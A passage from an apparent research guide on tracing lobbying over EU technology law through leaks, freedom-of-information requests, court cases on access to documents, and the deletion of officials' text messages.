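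Google replied that it had made its concerns clear in public and in private. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to Breton in a video call and said that he had neither seen nor approved the plan, according to Reuters' *Google CEO apologises for document*. The document therefore shows what some of Google's staff proposed, but not whether anybody did it. If the Commission released a letter from an American embassy objecting to the draft law, the letter would not show whether Google had asked for it. But a researcher who has read the plan knows to request such letters and compare their wording with Google's.

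The Uber Files are much larger, with more than 124,000 records from 2013 to 2017, including 83,000 emails. Mark MacGann, who had run Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave them to The Guardian, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). As ICIJ's *How we unearthed Uber’s controversial playbook from a cache of employee communications* explains, reporters extracted meetings from the company's calendars, searched the emails to confirm that they had taken place, and compared them with officials' public declarations. They found more than 100 undisclosed meetings with public officials between 2014 and 2016, including twelve with Commission representatives. Some of those officials may have had no duty to declare the meetings. Even so, lobbying counts that rely on declared meetings may be too low.

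The files also contain private messages. In July 2015 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, asked Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, whether the company could trust the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve. Macron answered that Cazeneuve had accepted the "deal". Uber closed its unlicensed service UberPop, and the government later cut compulsory driver training from 250 hours to seven.

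A French parliamentary inquiry tried to establish whether the closure had been exchanged for the cut. It heard 120 people and had 525 documents from MacGann, 37 from Uber and more than 43 internal notes and emails from ministries, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023). Its rapporteur, the left-wing member Danielle Simonnet, concluded that there had been a deal. The ministers of the time and Uber's managers denied it. Anne Genetet, of Macron's party, replied that the hearings had revealed no new facts and no conflict of interest. The opening statement at an earlier hearing was that there had been no deal and that Uber's lobbying had largely failed, according to a transcript published by the Assemblée nationale. The inquiry's report did not find that Macron had acted unlawfully or gained personally, according to ICIJ's *French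 Uber Files inquiry criticizes Macron’s secret dealings with ride-hailing giant*.

The inquiry had the same difficulty with the Marseille-area prefect's order against illegal ride-hailing. Uber complained to Macron, who replied that he would look into it "personally", and a new order replaced the first. Cazeneuve and the prefect said the first order had a legal flaw. MacGann and taxi drivers said both orders served a political purpose. The messages show Uber's complaint and Macron's reply, but the prefect's reasons would be in the state's own files.

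### One job application in two sets of records

Neelie Kroes, a Dutch politician, was the EU's digital commissioner until late 2014. At the time, former commissioners needed the Commission's permission to take private-sector jobs during their first 18 months out of office. Kroes joined Uber's advisory board in May 2016, just after that period ended. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for all the paperwork authorising the move. The Commission answered that Kroes had not applied and that the job fell outside the period, according to the group's *Kroes-ing through the revolving door*.

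The Uber Files showed in 2022 that she had asked for permission in 2015. Euronews' *What do the leaked Uber files reveal about revolving doors in Europe* (2022) reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this. The earlier answer may have been accurate about the job that began in May 2016, but it left out the 2015 request.

The leaked emails suggested that Uber wanted the relationship kept secret. One note advised that Kroes's name should never appear on a document. The official correspondence, which the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money uncovered in 2023, shows how the Commission handled her request to take the job. After the ethics committee advised against it, the Commission's secretary-general urged Kroes to withdraw the request. She objected that the Commission ought to decide, and wrote that she did not intend "to circumvent the principle of transparency". The Commission's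 president, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied that he would be "very grateful" if she withdrew, and in December 2015 she did. Brussels Signal's *EC ‘sought to cover up request by former Commissioner Neelie Kroes’* (2023) summarises the letters. An access request by Follow the Money also revealed three similar withdrawals in 2015, though the Commission withheld the details on privacy grounds.

The leak exposed the hidden application, and the letters showed that the Commission had asked for its withdrawal, so neither set of records would have been enough on its own. Kroes denies having had any formal or informal role at Uber before May 2016. The EU's anti-fraud office cleared her in December 2023, according to NL Times' *Neelie Kroes*. Dutch police halted an investigation into possible corruption involving her and the tax office a year later, according to Dutch News' *Dutch anti-corruption law needs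 shaking up, prosecutors say* (2025).

### Drafts that arrive early

A leaked draft is valuable mainly for its timing, because the institutions eventually publish the laws they adopt. Governments reportedly received the consolidated AI Act on 21 January 2024. The next day Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, published the 892-page four-column document, citing the "massive public attention" to the law. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament, then shared a 258-page version of the agreed text under her own name, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. According to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), the Council presidency officially circulated the final compromise to governments on 26 January. All 27 endorsed it on 2 February.

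Outsiders thus had eleven days to read the text before the ambassadors' vote. Law firms used the time to brief clients, but critics had little chance of changing the text because the negotiators had settled the substance in December. Governments were short of time too, and Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the Act for the German chancellery, told Tech Monitor that the schedule was "incredibly tight".

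The Digital Omnibus leaked in November 2025, at a more useful moment, because the Commission had not yet adopted its proposal. Privacy campaigners attacked a clause that would have narrowed the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data, such as information about health. The official proposal of 19 November did not contain the clause. Campaigners may have caused the change, but the Commission's own departments also review such drafts, and one of them may have objected first. Without the leak, outsiders comparing official texts would not have known that the Commission had dropped the clause.

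Once the Omnibus reached the Council, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described a working document dated 11 February 2026, which contained 226 pages of governments' comments on the AI part. Agence Europe's readers learned of these comments during the talks, whereas De Capitani had obtained similar compilations on migration only after the laws had passed. But Agence Europe is a subscription service, so people who already paid to follow EU affairs were best placed to use the leak.

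### Who leaks, and what they leave out

People who leak documents have motives that may affect what they release. MacGann says he wanted to correct what he and Uber had told governments about the benefits for drivers, and he accepts part of the blame. Uber pointed out that he had praised the company when he left, and had since sued it over a bonus and won a €550,000 settlement. MacGann answered that he had contacted The Guardian five months before Uber settled. ICIJ's *Ex-Uber lobbyist Mark MacGann comes forward as source of the Uber Files* includes both accounts. His grievance is a reason to ask which emails he did not have or did not pass on, though it doesn't make the emails false. The source of the Coreper minutes is unknown, so nobody can judge how the leaker's motives affected what was released.

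Journalists then make a further selection from the leaked records. Maggiore and colleagues quote no government that resisted the exemptions and attribute no position to Germany, the largest member state, so a reader cannot tell whether the other governments agreed, objected or kept quiet. An institution that refuses part of a request normally has to identify what it is withholding, so the applicant knows roughly what is missing, but a leak comes with no such list. ICIJ calls its own cache "only a small slice of a larger reality".

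A quotation can also leave out conditions in the original. In November 2023 the French government wrote to the Council that it was "very important" to be able to search for people expressing a religious belief or political opinion. Maggiore and colleagues include the condition that followed, which limited such searches to people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk. Ugo Bernalicis, an opposition member of the French parliament, omitted that condition when he quoted the letter in the chamber in January 2025, and again in a written question that May (Assemblée nationale, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*). He did include the phrase "on the basis of objective criteria", which Investigate Europe's version omits. Each shortened quotation makes the French request look broader than it was.

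Readers could settle such questions if they had the documents. Netzpolitik published the Council's trilogue text, so anyone can compare it with the Act, as above. Maggiore and colleagues print only extracts. ICIJ will not publish the Uber Files, because it does not release personal data in bulk. That is a good reason, but everyone else must rely on the reporters' selection. In a July 2022 letter published by LobbyControl (2022), campaign groups urged the Commission to ask the newspapers for the documents about Kroes.

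Investigators can run into the same problem. The journalist Peter Teffer requested the anti-fraud office's report on Kroes, and quoted from the redacted copy he received in *Report Neelie Kroes* (Teffer, 2023). In the report, the office complained that "selective disclosure" by a key witness, whose name it blacked out, had "hampered" its understanding of events. The European Ombudsman's *The European Anti-Fraud Office’s failure to send an adequate reply* (2024) records that in June 2024 a witness in the investigation complained that the office had not presented his evidence neutrally. Outsiders have neither the evidence nor the unredacted report, so they cannot judge whose account is right.

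### Checking and citing a leaked document

The most convincing test of a leaked document is how the person or organisation it embarrasses reacts. Pichai's apology in effect authenticated the Google plan, and Barrot's answer confirmed that France had sought the exemptions, though not every word of the minutes. Denials matter too. Kalanick's spokesperson questioned whether the Uber documents were authentic, The Hustle reported, but Uber itself admitted past "mistakes" and did not use that doubt as a defence.

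Leaked records can also be checked against independent ones. ICIJ compared Uber's calendars with lobbying registers and officials' published diaries. A leaked draft can be compared with the official text that follows. Legislators kept exactly 16 of the 19 crimes listed in one leaked draft, a match that a forger would have had trouble producing. Access requests can help too. In August 2022 the Commission refused to release its exchange of letters with Kroes about the press reports but confirmed that it existed, according to *Kroes letter exchange*, a later request for the same letters.

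An authentic document may still contain false statements. A lobbyist reporting to his employer has an incentive to exaggerate his influence, and a diplomat taking notes may misunderstand a colleague. A leaked email is good evidence of what its author wrote to the recipient, but weaker evidence of what a minister thought.

The ethics of using a leaked document depend on how the researcher got it and what it contains. Citing a leaked text that a news organisation has already checked and published seems justified when it concerns the making of a public law, as long as the researcher says it was leaked and reports any dispute over it. Encouraging an official to hand over papers is more serious, because the official could be fired or prosecuted. The EU's 2019 whistle-blower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, so someone who leaks an ordinary negotiating paper probably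 cannot rely on it.

Researchers who hold unpublished files should remove private details and the names of junior staff who are irrelevant to the argument, check that the files' hidden data does not identify the source, and give the people concerned a chance to reply. Information disclosed by accident needs the same care. In April 2024 the anti-fraud office sent Teffer a new copy of the Kroes report, then told him that a technical fault had affected the redactions and replaced the copy with the earlier version. An applicant who finds a name under a failed redaction has broken no rule by reading it, but still has to decide whether the public interest justifies publishing it.

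## What do requests to national governments show?

National ministries hold some of the records of how the AI Act was made, and researchers can request these only under national freedom of information laws. Neus Vidal and Nasir Muftić spent more than a year using those laws to ask seven European governments for records of their meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI. FragDenStaat, a German transparency organisation, published the results. *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* (Vidal, 2025) describes the replies from five of the seven governments.

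| Authority asked | What came back | Reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Department for Business and Trade | Redacted documents | Personal data, for the names of ministry staff at the meetings; companies' commercial interests |
| UK, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Nothing | Answering would cost more than the legal limit |
| Germany, Federal Chancellery | A warning that fees might apply | Answering would take extensive work |
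| Ireland, Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment | Redacted documents | Companies' commercial interests and their expectation of confidentiality |
| Spain, Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | No minutes | Minutes are internal notes, which the transparency law does not cover |
| Denmark, Ministry of Digital Government and Gender Equality | Confirmation that meetings took place | Nobody took minutes |

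The governments admitted to many meetings with companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The two researchers learned little else, and some of the documents they received were blacked out except for a couple of words. Vidal argues that this secrecy stops the public from scrutinising the companies' influence. Her argument is fair, but the replies can't show whether the companies had any influence, and she does not say how many documents each government held or released.

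She contrasts the national governments with the EU institutions, whose meetings with industry she considers "relatively accessible". Commissioners and senior officials publish lists of their meetings, but letters are less accessible, since The Irish Times waited a year for those that technology executives had sent to Commissioner Virkkunen.

### Why the replies are hard to compare

Neither Spain nor Denmark released any minutes. The Danish ministry said it had none. The Spanish ministry cited a rule that lets authorities refuse requests for auxiliary material such as notes, so its minutes may exist and may record what the companies wanted. A study that counted released minutes would record zero for both countries and miss this difference.

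A refusal on cost grounds is even harder to interpret. A British ministry can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules convert into 24 hours of staff time. The science department may have refused because it had a lot of correspondence about AI, or because its staff could not search it easily. As the department in charge of AI policy, it may have the most relevant records of any British ministry but have released the fewest. The business department answered the same researchers under the same law, so a department's filing matters as well as the law. Replies may also depend on who is asking, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

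German authorities can charge for answering requests. Simple answers are free and others cost up to €500, according to FIM-Portal's *Zugang zu amtlichen Informationen nach Informationsfreiheitsgesetz Erteilung*, an entry in a government catalogue of public services. An applicant in Berlin might therefore be able to pay for a search that an applicant in London would have to narrow.

These differences affect what the public knows about lobbying on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government the position papers that companies sent to member states during the trilogues. Sweden has had a law on public access to official documents since the eighteenth century. Other capitals presumably received the same papers, but someone who saw only the released copies might think that companies had focused on Stockholm.

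A researcher can use the differences between governments by asking several of them for the same document. If two governments hold the same company paper and only one releases it, the cause must be the law or how officials apply it, because the lobbying was identical. Asking several governments also makes it more likely that one will release the document. National authorities had already released the Thorn papers on child abuse detection while the Commission was still refusing to do so.

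### A narrower request to a British department

The British science department did release material about meetings with technology companies to an applicant who made a narrower request. From the government's published list of ministers' meetings, the applicant picked five held by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Two, with Amazon and Meta, took place on 9 July 2024, in his first week in office. The others were with the competition regulator, Microsoft, and a group that included Google, Amazon Web Services and the Startup Coalition. In April 2025 the applicant asked for "briefings, readouts and other memoranda" about the five meetings.

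The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) lists the outcome as partial disclosure. It is dated 5 June, 38 working days after the request. The usual limit is 20 working days, but British law allows extra time when officials have to weigh the public interest in releasing information.

Officials who are given five dates and five sets of names know which files to open, so the cost limit is much less of an obstacle. Briefings and readouts are also more useful than a list of meetings. A briefing can show whether the department already had a position on what a company wanted, and a readout gives the department's version of what the company said. The same department had released Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT to a journalist earlier that year.

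The method only works for meetings on the public list, which omits most meetings held by less senior officials. British files also have limited value for the history of the AI Act. The UK had left the EU before the Commission proposed the law and had no vote on it, so its papers mainly show what companies told a government that was making its own policy.

### The American AI commission

In the United States, a lawsuit made an official body more open while it was still working on AI policy. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the country should develop AI for defence and security. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, according to Law & Crime. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, sent the commission an FOI request and got no answer. In September 2019 it sued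 the commission and the Department of Defense. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) asked the court to make them comply with their transparency duties.

The case depended on two laws. EPIC had requested the commission's existing records under the Freedom of Information Act. The other law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without waiting for a request.

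In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the government first argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to the commission. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this on 3 December 2019, finding that the commission was an agency under the Act's plain wording. EPIC (2019) reported that he compared the government's invitation not to read the Act literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child".

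The government then used that ruling to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. On 1 June 2020, McFadden again ruled against the government in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), holding that Congress could impose both sets of duties on one body. He ordered the commission to hold open meetings and publish its records regularly.

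The records were less striking than the rulings. EPIC (2020) singled out a report on best practices for advisory commissions that the AI commission had received in early 2019. The report contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation. The omission is consistent with EPIC's complaint that the commission gave little thought to openness, but it is weak evidence of why the commission met in private. It also doesn't show what technology companies wanted from the commission or whether they got it.

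The order to meet in public probably mattered more. The commission's final report was due in March 2021, according to FedScoop, so outsiders could follow about the last nine months of its work. The two sides settled in July 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that EPIC called the case "a great success" that had opened "key meetings" to the public. EPIC was judging its own lawsuit, but its description of the rulings is accurate.

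EPIC got its first ruling less than ten weeks after it sued, while De Capitani waited more than two years for his judgment on the migration papers. But the commission could only give advice, and a researcher tracing how one of its recommendations became law could not use FOI requests to get records from Congress, which is exempt.

### Germany's plan to narrow the right

Governments can also change the laws that researchers depend on. According to *Reform of the Freedom of Information Act*, a summary by the law firm Scheja & Partners, German federal law has generally given any person an unconditional right to request official information from federal authorities since 2006. The exceptions are extensive. *Informationsfreiheit als Garant liberaler Demokratien* (2026), a Max Planck Society essay from Humanistischer Pressedienst, describes the German law as deficient by European standards even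 without the planned changes.

On 1 July 2026 the leaders of Germany's governing coalition, the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), agreed to restrict the right to request information from authorities. Point 32 of their decision, which the civil liberties group Humanistische Union reprints in full in *Informationsfreiheit im Grundgesetz verankern!*, would confine the right to natural persons who have a "legitimate interest" in the information and cannot get it under other rules. Authorities would black out the names of their staff, and fees would follow the principle of covering costs. The coalition also promised to give more weight to protecting areas such as critical infrastructure, counter-espionage and scientific research. It would consider limiting the right to Germans and other EU citizens who live in Germany.

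Some critics described the plan as more settled than it was. In a press release, the information commissioner of the state of Bremen (LfDI Bremen, 2026) presented the residence and nationality conditions as decided and said that whole areas would fall outside the law. The coalition had only agreed to examine the conditions, and its wording on sensitive areas was vague. The commissioner's second claim proved nearly correct, because four months later the interior ministry drafted exemptions for whole sectors.

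The coalition said the reform would protect officials from hostility and threats, make the state more resilient at a time of threats from inside and outside the country, and make a complicated law easier to understand. The SPD's parliamentary leader, Matthias Miersch, said there was "obvious abuse, especially from abroad", according to *SPD verteidigt Reform des Informationsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026). Supporters also claimed that some requests cost several hundred thousand euros to answer. If such costs were common, they would be a good reason for reform, since the staff who answer the requests have other work to do.

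The evidence for these claims is thin. In a parliamentary motion, *Informationsfreiheit stärken statt beschneiden*, Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2026) argue that the government could not document either mass abuse or costs on that scale. They are Green members of the opposition, but they base this on the government's answer to a written question and give the number of the parliamentary paper, so anyone can check. They also quote the conference of German information commissioners, which found that the existing exceptions already protect security and can adapt to new threats. Reuter (2026), in *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken*, reports FragDenStaat's statement that the government had to admit in court that it had no evidence of sensitive information ever becoming public through a request. Officials could reply that a hostile state might piece together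 many harmless answers. But present law lets them refuse a particular request when they see such a danger, so this risk does not by itself justify asking every applicant for a reason.

The "legitimate interest" test would make the biggest difference to research. Applicants do not have to explain their requests now, but under the plan they would have to justify wanting a file before knowing what was in it. Journalists and academics might well pass, but they would first have to make their case, probably to the authority that held the file.

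Limiting requests to natural persons would also affect the groups that produced most of the published evidence on technology lobbying. FragDenStaat, Corporate Europe Observatory or a newspaper would have to ask through an individual. The European Centre for Press and Media Freedom (ECPMF) expressed alarm at the effect on journalism in *The German government's reform package undermines the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). Requests often take months or years, and ECPMF points out that a request could fail if the person who made it fell ill or changed jobs. Companies would also lose the right to make requests.

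The effect of the new fees depends on how much of the cost of a request the coalition intends to recover. Fees are now capped at €500, and the Federal Chancellery charged one applicant €250 for files on the 2021 coalition talks. If some requests really cost hundreds of thousands of euros, almost no private individual could afford to pay the full cost.

### Where the German plan stands

The plan met more resistance than the people who proposed it seem to have expected. According to Reuter's *Angriff auf Informationsfreiheit sorgt weiter für heftige Kritik* (2026), the federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information called it "undemocratic". The interior ministry was reportedly considering taking responsibility for freedom of information away from her office, so the office had something to lose. Some in Miersch's parliamentary group opposed much of the plan in a position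 paper. In September the government said it was still working on the reform, according to *Regierung hält an Reform von Informationsfreiheitsgesetz fest* (2026). By November more than 680,000 people had signed a petition against it.

The interior ministry, under Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU, then tried a different approach. Its draft, leaked on 5 November, would adapt transparency duties "for the appropriate protection of critical infrastructure", according to the title quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Erneuter Angriff auf die Informationsfreiheit in Deutschland* (2026). FragDenStaat, which published the draft, says it would exempt information about energy, transport, finance, health, water, food, information technology and telecommunications from the federal FOI law.

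The federal commissioner's office also objected to this version. One of its department heads called the draft "legally questionable" because it would block access to large parts of what the law now covers (Reuter, 2026, *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“*). Timo Lange of LobbyControl said that cronyism and mismanagement in public infrastructure would become harder to uncover. Arne Semsrott of FragDenStaat thinks the July plan has failed for now and that the ministry is pursuing the same aim indirectly. The draft still needs approval from the cabinet and the Bundestag, the German parliament, and the SPD has promised no step backwards on transparency.

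The exemption for information technology matters most to anyone studying technology rules. If the final law defines the sector broadly, a request like the one Vidal and Muftić sent to the Chancellery could fail before anybody estimated the cost of answering it. If the exemption covers only details such as the location of cables and the defences of computer networks, people could still request a company's letter about the AI Act.

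### Changes in the German states and Austria

Like the federal government, several German states are moving to restrict access to information. Brandenburg, following Berlin, is drafting limits to its access law to protect critical infrastructure, according to Baack (2026), in *Auch Brandenburg will Informationszugang einschränken*. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's government has proposed that people who live outside the state should lose the right to information. Authorities could still choose to answer them if they showed a legitimate interest, according to Saarland's data protection authority, Datenschutzzentrum Saarland. Bavaria and Lower Saxony have no general FOI law to restrict, while Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have a reputation as models of openness. Differences in access law would therefore make it hard to compare lobbying even between Munich and Hamburg, just as they make it hard to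 compare countries.

Austria, by contrast, has replaced a long tradition of official secrecy with a law that requires authorities to justify refusals. They must also publish information of general interest that they create from 1 September 2025 onwards, including studies, expert opinions and contracts worth at least €100,000, according to a document from the Austrian parliament. Studies that ministries commission on technology policy should therefore become public without a request, unless one of the law's grounds for secrecy applies.

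Austrian politicians disagree about how much the law changes. In speeches published by the Österreichisches Parlament, one member called it a milestone after a hundred years in which people had gone from office to office as supplicants. Another objected that the government had merely "swapped the name tags", because official secrecy would continue as a duty of confidentiality. Officials, he or she said, would still have to decide file by file whether they were obliged to release a document or forbidden to.

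If that critic is wrong, researchers will find far more Austrian records about technology companies from late 2025 than from earlier years. They would have to account for the new law before concluding that the companies had become more active in Vienna.

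## Which records are never made or kept?

Austria's publication duty, like the EU Regulation, applies only to documents that exist. Denmark's digital ministry told Vidal and Muftić that nobody had taken minutes of its meetings with technology companies, so a stronger access law would not have helped them. Officials also settle matters by phone and text message. A researcher can obtain a record of these exchanges only if somebody made and kept one, and if officials later look for it in the right place.

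### From a conversation to a released document

If a lobbyist phones a Commission official about a clause in the AI Act, the call leaves no document unless one of them makes a note. A text message is a document as soon as it is sent, because the Regulation covers content in any medium. The Commission's records rules require a document to be registered if it contains "important information which is not short-lived" or may call for follow-up. In practice, the recipient of a text applies that test first, since the message gets into the system only if the recipient passes it on.

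The Commission says it cannot register every file its staff create and receive, which must be true of any large office. But the test for what to register requires staff to guess what will matter later. A text in which a lobbyist suggests one word for a definition may look trivial on the day but later be the only evidence of where the word came from.

Unregistered documents often don't last. The Commission automatically deletes internal emails after a time and periodically replaces commissioners' phones for security, and anyone can delete a text by hand. Officials can also miss a message that has survived. In 2021 an applicant asked for the text messages that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged with the head of a pharmaceutical company about Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission asked her private office, or Cabinet, to look only for documents that met the registration criteria.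 The Cabinet reported none, and the Commission looked no further, although a press interview had mentioned the messages. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG on how the European Commission handled requests*, the Ombudsman found maladministration because this was not a proper search.

An institution may reply that it holds no such document because nobody took notes on a call, because somebody deleted a text message, or because nobody looked for the message. The applicant usually can't tell which reason applies.

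### The presumption that the reply is true

Courts presume that officials are telling the truth when they say they hold no document. This presumption is practical, because officials can hardly prove that they do not have a document. Without it, an applicant could prolong any dispute by insisting that someone was hiding something.

The applicant can rebut the presumption with any kind of "relevant and consistent evidence". Arguing that a well-run administration would have kept such a document is not enough. The evidence normally has to come from outside the institution's files, for instance from an interview, an auditor's report or the other party to the conversation. If it convinces the judges, the institution must plausibly explain why it does not have the document.

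### Stevi and The New York Times v Commission

The leading case began with a New York Times report of 28 April 2021, based on two interviews. It said that von der Leyen had exchanged texts and calls with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, for a month, and that the calls had led to several vaccine deals. In May 2022 Matina Stevi, who wrote the article, requested all the text messages between the two since January 2021. The Commission missed its deadline, then replied that it held none, and in November 2022 rejected her appeal on the same ground. Stevi and her newspaper sued, and on 14 May 2025 a bench of fifteen judges annulled the refusal.

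According to the General Court (2025), the applicants only had to show that the Commission had held the messages at some point, even if it no longer had them when it answered. Otherwise an institution could defeat any request by saying that it could not find the document.

They offered the article, the transcripts of Stevi's interviews with von der Leyen and Bourla, and a report by the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending. Bourla had told Stevi that he and von der Leyen "exchanged text messages" when they needed to discuss something. Von der Leyen had spoken of their contacts without mentioning texts. The auditors had found that she conducted preliminary negotiations with Pfizer and its partner BioNTech in March 2021. Those talks led to the EU's biggest vaccine contract, but the auditors received no information about them.

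The Commission correctly objected that only one passage in the transcripts, by Bourla, mentioned text messages. The applicants had also at first mistakenly attributed some of Bourla's statements to von der Leyen, and the auditors' report did not prove that anybody sent a text. But every piece of evidence pointed to informal contact between Bourla and von der Leyen, and the Commission offered nothing firm to counter it. In writing, it told the judges that it had "never denied" an exchange of texts. At the hearing in November 2024 it neither confirmed nor denied one, and suggested that the two might have texted to arrange their calls because the pandemic had made the usual planning through secretaries impossible. The judges found that its answers were imprecise and kept changing, and held that the applicants had rebutted the presumption.

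The Commission then had to account for the messages but could not. It had searched its vaccine contract files and asked the president's Cabinet, which checked the filing system and then looked outside it. But the Commission's lawyers could not tell the judges where the Cabinet had looked, whether it had checked von der Leyen's phone, or whether anybody had asked her. They said texts were not deleted automatically at the time and users could delete them by hand, but they did not say whether anyone had deleted these. They assumed she had since changed phones and did not know whether the old phone's contents had been moved to the new one.

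The Commission also argued that its staff would have registered the messages if they had been important. The judges replied that the Commission could not rely on the lack of registration alone, and had never explained why it considered texts about buying vaccines unimportant. They added that an institution cannot make the right of access meaningless by failing to register its documents.

### What the judgment left open

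The judges annulled the refusal because the Commission had breached the principle of good administration in handling the request. They therefore did not need to rule on the applicants' two other arguments, which concerned the definition of a document and the rule that the Regulation covers all documents an institution holds. A ruling on those might have settled whether an unregistered text counts as a document the Commission holds. The judges also did not decide whether officials should have kept these messages, whether anyone had deleted them unlawfully, or whether to grant the applicants' request that the court investigate the facts itself.

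The judgment did not produce any messages either. The Commission searched again, this time including the president's phone, and adopted a new decision saying that it had found nothing. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission now said that the texts had existed, and that in summer 2021 von der Leyen's head of Cabinet had judged them "short-lived" and in need of no follow-up, so nobody had kept them. The judges had been told much less. Three years after that assessment, the Commission would not confirm in court that the messages had existed. Its lawyers may not have known about the assessment, which would itself be a failure of the search.

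The head of Cabinet assessed the messages after the newspaper had revealed them. It is unclear whether the assessment also came after the first access request. The Ombudsman's office has declined to investigate this because it thought the sequence was unlikely to be reconstructed four years later. The office accepted as plausible that the texts no longer existed in 2025. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the texts only arranged phone calls, which would make the assessment reasonable, or discussed doses or prices, which would not.

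### President Macron's Signal message

The Ombudsman's office decided to pursue the problem through a more recent case, in which Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, had requested the French president's message about the Mercosur trade deal. *Mercosur deal* (Liboreiro, 2025) reported the opening of the inquiry that September.

The Commission did not dispute that the message had existed. Emmanuel Macron sent it on 28 or 29 January 2024 through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and von der Leyen's phone was set to delete messages after a fixed time. The Commission said that the message only repeated France's known position and had "no particular administrative or legal effect", and that it therefore had no duty to register it.

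The Secretariat-General registered Fanta's request on 31 January and passed it to the president's Cabinet on 2 February. The Secretariat-General told him that it was "still consulting" and would miss its 13 March deadline, according to the correspondence he published as *Macron's Mercosur text message to Von der Leyen* (Fanta, 2024). But the Ombudsman's staff inspected the file and found no reminder to the Cabinet or other attempt to follow up. He received no decision until he appealed, 15 months after making the request.

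It is unclear whether the message was still on the phone at the time of the request, because the Commission refused to tell the Ombudsman how long the phone kept messages, saying that this too was a security matter. Signal's preset timers range from 30 seconds to four weeks, and the Secretariat-General registered the request two or three days after Macron wrote. The message was probably gone by then if the timer was set to one day, but officials could still have saved it if the timer was set to one week.

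The Commission's security argument for disappearing messages deserves to be taken seriously. Its representatives said staff must switch them on to limit the damage from cyberattacks, since an intruder cannot steal a deleted message. An internal checklist from July 2022 recommends the setting. According to heise online's *Signal Messenger*, a spokesperson also mentioned storage space on the phone, which is a much less persuasive reason to delete text.

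Fanta saw a contradiction, because the Commission's guidelines allow Signal only for information that is already public, so a leak should do little harm. A leak could still do harm, since leaders may not always follow the guidelines and a spy can learn from even trivial messages who is talking to whom. That danger is a reason to clear the phone, but the Commission could first copy the messages to a secure file. The Commission says staff already do this for messages with important content. The underlying disagreement is over who decides what is important and whether anyone can check the decision afterwards.

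In her recommendation of 3 June 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found maladministration in the delay. She accepted that the Commission no longer had the message and made no finding that anyone had deleted it improperly. She recommended that the Commission monitor requests sent to commissioners' Cabinets, for example with a dedicated mailbox and automatic reminders.

She made two proposals about deletion, both only as suggestions. The first was that officials preserve any requested document, registered or not, from the moment of the request until all appeals have ended. The second was that the Commission keep, for a reasonable period, the messages about its work that commissioners exchange with heads of state or government and with ministers. She reasoned that without a copy, neither she nor the court could verify that Macron had merely repeated a known position. The second suggestion would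 not cover a text from a technology company's lobbyist, but the first would if somebody requested the text before it was deleted.

The Commission sent its reply on 25 August, nine days before the deadline, and the European Ombudsman (2026) published it on 18 September. The Commission is keeping automatic deletion for texts and Signal messages, citing IT security, according to heise online's *EU-Kommission bleibt trotz Rüge bei automatischer Löschung von Chat-Nachrichten* (2026). In December 2025, Anjinho told Euronews that criticism was "in order" if citizens could not get information, but she also described the Commission as "committed" to the transparency rules.

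Automatic deletion makes the Stevi judgment easier for the Commission to satisfy. In 2025 the judges complained that they could not tell whether somebody had deleted the Pfizer texts deliberately or a device had done it. An institution that sets every phone to delete messages can now truthfully answer in every case that the device did it. An applicant would have to argue that the setting itself breaches the duty, also recognised in the judgment, to keep documents in a predictable and non-arbitrary way. The General Court may consider that argument in two pending challenges to the Commission's 2024 access rules, which tell staff to follow the Commission's recommendations on disappearing messages. Anjinho has declined to take a position on the rules until the court decides.

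### A journalist's WhatsApp exchange and a leaders' group chat

Fanta tested the Stevi judgment in September 2025 by asking for the WhatsApp messages between Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, and a Politico journalist. Politico had quoted from the messages, so they had clearly existed. The Commission replied that it held none, because they had disappeared from Ribera's device in line with its security recommendations.

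In his appeal, Fanta (2025) argued that this repeated the failings of the Pfizer case. That is somewhat overstated, since the Commission said that Ribera did not hold the messages and gave a reason for their disappearance. His better point is that the Commission did not say when the messages disappeared, or whether anybody tried to stop the deletion after his request. He also read the judgment as making registration irrelevant to access, but the judges held only that a lack of registration does not by itself prove that the Commission lacks a document.

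Applicants usually can't recover a disappearing message by asking the other party to it, because the timer in Signal and WhatsApp applies to the whole conversation and deletes the text from both phones. A request can succeed only if it arrives before the timer runs out or if one of the two people saved a copy.

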